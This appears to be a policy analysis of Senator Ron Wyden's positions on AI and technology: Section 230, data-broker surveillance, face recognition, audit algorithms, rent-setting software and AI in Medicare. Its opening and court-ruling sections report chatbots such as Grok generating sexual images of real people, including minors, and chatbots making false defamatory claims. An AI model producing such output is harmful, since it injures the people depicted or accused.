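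Wyden held X responsible for the pictures its chatbot generated. "AI chatbots are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate," he said in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*, adding that states should act if Trump's Justice Department would not. States need his interpretation to hold because Section 230 overrides state claims that conflict with it, whereas it has never blocked federal criminal charges. X would have a much better defense if a user had made the same pictures with other software and uploaded them, although a 2025 federal law now requires platforms to remove such images on request.

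Wyden also joined Senators Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján in asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. In the letter, which Wyden's office published with *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they wrote that inaction would "make a mockery of your moderation practices." They contrasted such inaction with how quickly the stores had dropped apps for reporting immigration raids after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

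This request is in tension with Wyden's usual objection to making companies police speech, because removing the X app would have made a great deal of lawful conversation harder to reach. In his defense, the senators asked the stores to enforce their own rules, and the letter had no legal force.

Minnesota has since done roughly what he asked of the states by passing a law that lets officials fine companies that enable people to create AI nudes of real people. Three days before the law took effect, Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal court for an emergency order to block it. The judge refused, partly because the company had waited nearly three months, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). In September the court again declined to suspend the law while the case continues, according to MPR News'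 *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

*xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI has sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Winning would not clear xAI, because the user and the company can both be at fault.

### What courts have decided about AI

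The clearest rulings concern fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal district court in Northern California, decided two such cases against Meta on the same day in March 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares them.

In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea into finished text and images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but the language it produced was "still the creation of Meta." In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, and he held that Section 230 barred their claims. Wyden draws almost exactly the same distinction. In *Bouck*, Seeborg also rejected the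 idea that a user's prompt makes the output the user's alone. This is only one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, though, and other courts don't have to follow it.

Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case in June, reasoning that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. Removing Section 230 takes away one defense, but a claimant must still prove a legal wrong. In a libel case, that generally means proving a false and damaging statement of fact and some fault by the company.

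Other prominent AI cases say less about Section 230 than their results might suggest:

- **OpenAI:** ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230 and won under ordinary defamation law, arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the answer as fact, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*
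- **Character.AI:** A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. The company relied on the First Amendment and had not raised Section 230, an expert told Fortune (2025). The judge let the case proceed in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, the Daily Journal reported.
- **Google:** The activist Robby Starbuck says Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him. A Delaware judge let his suit proceed in July 2026, saying that this stage depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
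- **xAI:** Three Tennessee teenagers sued over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs, a case that could test Section 230, as Miller (2026) noted in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. In a separate class action, the parties were still fighting over whether to move the case to Texas when KQED published *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

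The companies' lawyers probably doubt the Section 230 defense, but they also have a tactical reason to avoid it, so their silence isn't necessarily an admission that Wyden is right. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that raising the defense could provoke a ruling that AI output isn't speech at all, and the companies would then lose their First Amendment arguments too. Crowell & Moring still regarded AI summaries as an open question in August 2026. The trend favors Wyden, but he doesn't yet have an appellate ruling to support his view.

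### The changes he opposes

Wyden's reading requires no new law, but Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in 2023 that would deny Section 230 protection whenever a claim involves a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. Critics, including in Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, asked why the bill was needed if the law already excluded AI output. Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt, so that objection isn't decisive. The bill's breadth is a bigger problem, because it could remove protection from a site whose user had merely polished a post with the site's AI tool, even if everything unlawful in the post came from the user. Wyden did not cosponsor the bill, and searches found no statement from him for or against it, so his agreement that chatbot output is unprotected shouldn't count as an endorsement.

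Wyden opposes repealing Section 230 outright or setting a date for it to expire, as Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed in December 2025. Supporters of an expiry date hope it would force Congress to agree on a replacement. Wyden and Cox doubted in 2023 that such agreement existed, because critics disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less. They also objected that the proposals then before Congress would put the government in charge of what platforms publish.

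Section 230 has been hardest for Wyden to defend on child safety. The EARN IT Act, first introduced in 2020, would have exposed platforms to more state and private suits over child sexual abuse material. Wyden argued that it would discourage companies from offering encryption so strong that even they can't read users' messages. His alternative, the Invest in Child Safety Act, would spend $5 billion on investigators, prosecutors and services for children. That would help catch offenders, but it would give victims no new claim against a platform that had ignored the abuse.

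In July 2024 Wyden was one of three senators to vote against the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate 91 to 3. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design features did not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and depression among minors. Its sponsors said the duty applied to design and not to what users post. Wyden feared that a future administration would use it anyway to press companies to remove information about abortion or material for gay and transgender teenagers. The House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

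## His bills and inquiries on surveillance, tax audits, rents and health insurance

Wyden's general bill on algorithms has never left committee, and no appeals court has yet ruled on his reading of Section 230. He has sometimes gotten results faster by pursuing one system at a time. If his letters don't settle the matter, he often writes a narrow bill. He has worked longest on the government's purchases of personal data.

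### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Government lawyers have read the ruling as a limit on forcing companies to give up data, not on buying it. A weather app or a game records a phone's location, advertising companies pass the record along, and a data broker sells it with millions of others. A 1986 privacy law generally stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover most brokers.

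Much of what the public knows about these purchases comes from Wyden's questions. The Defense Intelligence Agency told his office in 2021 that its analysts had searched purchased records of Americans' movements in five investigations. In late 2023 he held up the confirmation of a new director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which then disclosed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic, which can show the websites a person visits. Wyden told the Senate that FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau buys location data (*Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*, 2026). Agencies still disclose little without prompting. In November, Sherman urged Congress to make federal law enforcement reveal what data it buys and how it uses it (*Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026).

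Wyden first introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021 with Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican. Its latest text is part of a larger surveillance bill, U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). If the FBI wanted to know whose phones were near a protest, the bill would stop it from buying the list from a broker or getting it from another agency that had bought it. The ban would apply even if the names were removed, because it covers any data that someone could reasonably link back to a person or household. If the FBI broke the rule, prosecutors could not use the list or any evidence that came from it. With the proper court order, the FBI could still demand the records from a company.

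The bill makes exceptions for background checks done with the person's consent, rewards to whistleblowers, and information that people have made public themselves. The last exception does not cover location or biometric data, such as face scans. A separate section restricts the intelligence agencies. Earlier versions also covered state and local police, but the 2026 text would let them keep buying data if they published each year how much they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it concerned. This is a large concession because local departments do most of the country's policing.

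Security agencies say purchased data helps them find foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. According to Bang and Gallagher in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind without such sources. When the House took up the bill in April 2024, the Biden White House opposed it, arguing that American agencies would lose access to information that foreign governments and private companies could still buy.

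That is a fair complaint about the data market, but a marketing firm can't arrest the people whose locations it buys. The agencies have a better argument about the early stages of an investigation, when they may not yet have a suspect and so can't show a judge probable cause against anyone. The bill partly addresses this. It doesn't restrict data about foreigners abroad, and it lets law enforcement agencies buy a dataset that includes Americans' records if they can't reasonably exclude those records first. Staff would then have to design their searches to avoid them. Agencies would still lose a way to look for unknown suspects inside the United States.

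The House passed the bill by 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The 2026 version has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since March. Wyden's best chance of passing it is to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants, including messages Americans send to those foreigners. Wyden wants to require a warrant to search the Americans' messages, as well as ban the data purchases.

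A renewal without those changes failed in the Senate in June, 47 to 52. Democrats were protesting Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, while seven Republicans wanted more protection for citizens, the Washington Examiner reported in *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*. Section 702 lapsed that month, but a court approval allows collection to continue until March 2027. Supporters then hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the matter as unsettled in mid-November.

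Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favors acting on Section 702 now because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702", according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden would welcome a different version. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reported that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. A compromise could still require warrants for Section 702 searches without restricting data purchases.

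Two of his other bills would reduce the supply of data. The Protecting Americans' Data From Foreign Surveillance Act would let the government restrict bulk exports of sensitive personal data to unfriendly countries, which partly addresses the White House's complaint. The Mind Your Own Business Act would let people stop companies from selling or sharing their data, and executives who knowingly certified false privacy reports could go to prison for up to 20 years. Neither has become law. In August 2026 Wyden asked several state regulators to pursue companies that selectively ignore opt-out requests under existing state laws, according to Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*.

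### Why he thinks AI raises the stakes

Records on millions of people are of limited use if an analyst has to read them one at a time. A phone's location at night usually reveals its owner's address, and its daytime movements may show visits to a clinic, a church or a union office. An AI model can combine this location data with browsing records to write a profile of the owner, and do the same for everyone in a city. It may also guess at things the records don't contain. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bang and Gallagher that language models can infer personality traits and political leanings.

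A contract dispute made this prospect a political issue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Bang and Gallagher, citing the New York Times, wrote that the company had agreed to let the NSA use its technology on material collected under FISA but objected to its use for analyzing bulk commercial data on Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

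The Pentagon wanted to be free to put AI models to "any lawful use" and dismissed Anthropic's limits as "ideological whims". Six Democratic senators criticized the "any lawful use" standard in letters published by the Office of Senator Mark R. Warner in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026). A more serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier with a veto might use it at a dangerous moment. Wyden would probably agree about who should decide, but he objects that Congress hasn't done so, and that "lawful" therefore includes buying data on Americans who are suspected of nothing.

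In March he wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to ask whether their contracts with the US and foreign governments prohibited particular uses of their products, including the analysis of commercial location and browsing data. In his April speech he said that none of the four had denied that agencies could use their products to analyze such data on Americans, but he did not quote their replies. A company's failure to deny a possible use is weak evidence that the use is happening, and Anthropic had just lost its government business by objecting to this use.

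The dispute does show why a company's own rules offer limited protection, since an agency that dislikes one supplier's limits can try another. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

Wyden had vowed to "pull out all the stops" against the ban on Anthropic and to seek bipartisan legislation, as Dennis reported in *Senate's Wyden pledges battle over Pentagon ban on Anthropic*. Less than two weeks later he introduced the surveillance bill with one Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, and two Republicans, Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis. It would cut off much of the data at issue, and its warrant rule for Section 702 applies to "manual or automated" searches. But it largely revives a package from 2023, and it fulfills only the surveillance part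 of his promise, since none of its sections deals with AI contracts or the government's treatment of Anthropic.

"New tools require new rules," Wyden said in *Wyden on FISA Surveillance* (2026). His bill would extend an old rule, the warrant requirement, to data that agencies now buy. Relying on an old rule is probably an advantage, since the bill won't need rewriting each time AI models improve.

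### Face recognition and license plate readers

Wyden got his fastest result from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In late 2021 the agency announced that people would soon need an account with a private company, ID.me, to see their tax records online. To open one, they would have to take a video selfie, which software would compare with the photo on their identity document. ID.me first said it compared each face only with that person's own document, then admitted in January 2022 that it also searched a larger collection of faces for matches, to catch fraud.

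On February 7, 2022, Wyden asked the IRS to drop its face scan requirement. The agency announced the same day that it would move away from the system, and it soon offered a live video interview as an alternative. Republicans and civil liberties groups had also objected, so the change was not due to Wyden alone. The IRS kept ID.me as a contractor and face matching as an option, but people could now refuse a face scan and still access their tax records, without any new law.

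He has had less success with Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face search engine for police. The 2021 version of his data-purchase bill was aimed partly at Clearview, according to Robertson's *Lawmakers propose ban on police buying access to Clearview AI*. But the Border Patrol obtained access to the company's software in February 2026, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*.

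Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, and software that reads the license plates and lets police search the results. Many departments share their records in a national network, so an officer in one state can trace a car through another. In July 2025 Flock agreed with Wyden's office to block outside searches of Oregon's data if they concerned immigration or abortion. By October Wyden had concluded that the safeguard didn't work, because it depended on the reason an officer typed in, and an officer could just write "investigation". He also found that Flock had given federal immigration investigators and border agents access through pilot programs it had not properly disclosed. He said abuse was inevitable and urged communities to reconsider having the cameras at all.

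Flock maintains that police departments own their data and decide whom to share it with, and it had paused the federal pilots in August. This is accurate, but a city can't make an informed choice about sharing if it doesn't know who has access. In November 2025 Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the FTC to investigate Flock for not requiring a second login step to protect police accounts from stolen passwords. Flock said that 97 percent of its police customers had already turned this on.

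Senators from both parties raised concerns like Wyden's at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2026, saying that Flock's camera network might violate constitutional privacy rights (News From The States' *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say* (2026)). Congress has not acted, and towns and states still decide whether to use the cameras.

### Tax audits, policing and DOGE

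The IRS also uses software to choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), a Stanford-led team that included Treasury researchers tested the results for racial bias. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the team estimated it from names and neighborhoods and checked the method against voter records that include race. They applied it to about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

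Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, even though the software had no information about race. The researchers suspected this happened because the software was designed to find wrongly claimed credits, which the IRS can challenge cheaply by mail, rather than the largest amounts of unpaid tax, which often involve business income and take longer to examine. In their simulations, a system designed to find the most unpaid tax did not audit Black taxpayers at higher rates.

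Wyden, who then chaired the Finance Committee, pressed the incoming IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, for an explanation. Werfel wrote to him in May 2023 that the agency's initial research supported the finding. In September he told Wyden that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming this credit and several others, and would test changes to how it selected returns. Reducing audits means fewer people are wrongly audited, but it doesn't necessarily change the ratio between groups, which depends on which returns the software selects. The Algorithmic Accountability Act covers only companies, so it would not have required the IRS to run this test.

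Wyden had less effect on predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Critics warn that if police already patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, software that relies on their records will send them back there. The Justice Department told Wyden and other lawmakers that it had no complete record of which police forces had spent federal grants on such tools. In January 2024, the lawmakers asked the department to stop the funding until it could show that the tools did not discriminate. The department does not appear to have done so.

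In February 2025, staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, sought access to IRS systems that hold individual tax records. Wyden and Warren demanded an explanation, and within days the administration reportedly agreed to limit a DOGE employee to data without names. That June, after press reports that the software company Palantir was helping to build a searchable database of taxpayers, Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez questioned the company, which denied that it was building a master list of Americans. Existing law strictly limits who may see a tax return, so Wyden can use it to challenge this kind of access, which he can't do with data from a broker.

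### Software that sets rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords send it information that competitors wouldn't normally see, such as the rents tenants actually pay and how many apartments are empty. Suppose three companies own most of the large buildings in a neighborhood. If one cuts its rents to fill empty apartments, the others may have to follow. If all three take advice from software that uses everyone's figures, each can hold out for a higher rent with some confidence that the others will too. They don't have to speak to each other to do this, which makes it hard to prove the agreement that antitrust law usually requires.

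In January 2024 Wyden and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont introduced the Preventing the Algorithmic Facilitation of Rental Housing Cartels Act. It would ban a service from collecting rent or vacancy figures from two or more landlords, processing them with software and recommending rents or other lease terms. It would also ban landlords from hiring such a service. Landlords could still use software that relied on their own records and public listings. Congress has not passed the bill.

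RealPage and its customers answer that landlords can reject the software's recommendations, which are sometimes to lower the rent, and that rents are high because the country has built too few homes. The housing shortage surely explains more of the rise in rents than software does, but it doesn't explain why landlords need their competitors' private figures. President Biden's economic advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month.

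The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, train its models only on private data at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement achieved much of what Wyden wanted for tenants without his bill, but it binds only RealPage. The bill would bind every such service and would cover "historical" figures as well as current ones, so RealPage could not use the old data that the settlement allows.

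### AI in health insurance

The Finance Committee oversees Medicare and the IRS, so Wyden has more formal power over health insurance than over data brokers or rents. In February 2024 he held a hearing on AI in health care, where he warned about biased algorithms and promoted the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

Patients' families had already sued UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer in Medicare, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth says the estimate helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage. If staff treat the estimate as a deadline, a patient who heals slowly could lose coverage because most people heal faster. That February, Medicare told insurers that they may use algorithms but must base each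 decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The rule is sensible, though a patient will find it hard to prove that an employee merely followed the software.

The Trump administration has since brought AI into traditional Medicare, the government-run part of the program, which had seldom required approval before treatment. A pilot called WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, before Medicare agrees to pay. The administration chose treatments it considers prone to fraud or waste. A licensed clinician must confirm any denial.

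Wyden objects that the pilot brings the delays and denials of private plans into the program that many older people chose in order to avoid them. His best argument is that the contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves. Medicare can adjust the payments for quality, but a company still has a financial reason to set its software to flag requests as doubtful. The pilot started despite his objections. From January he will be able to call the officials who run it before his committee and ask how often the contractors refuse care and how many refusals patients overturn on appeal.
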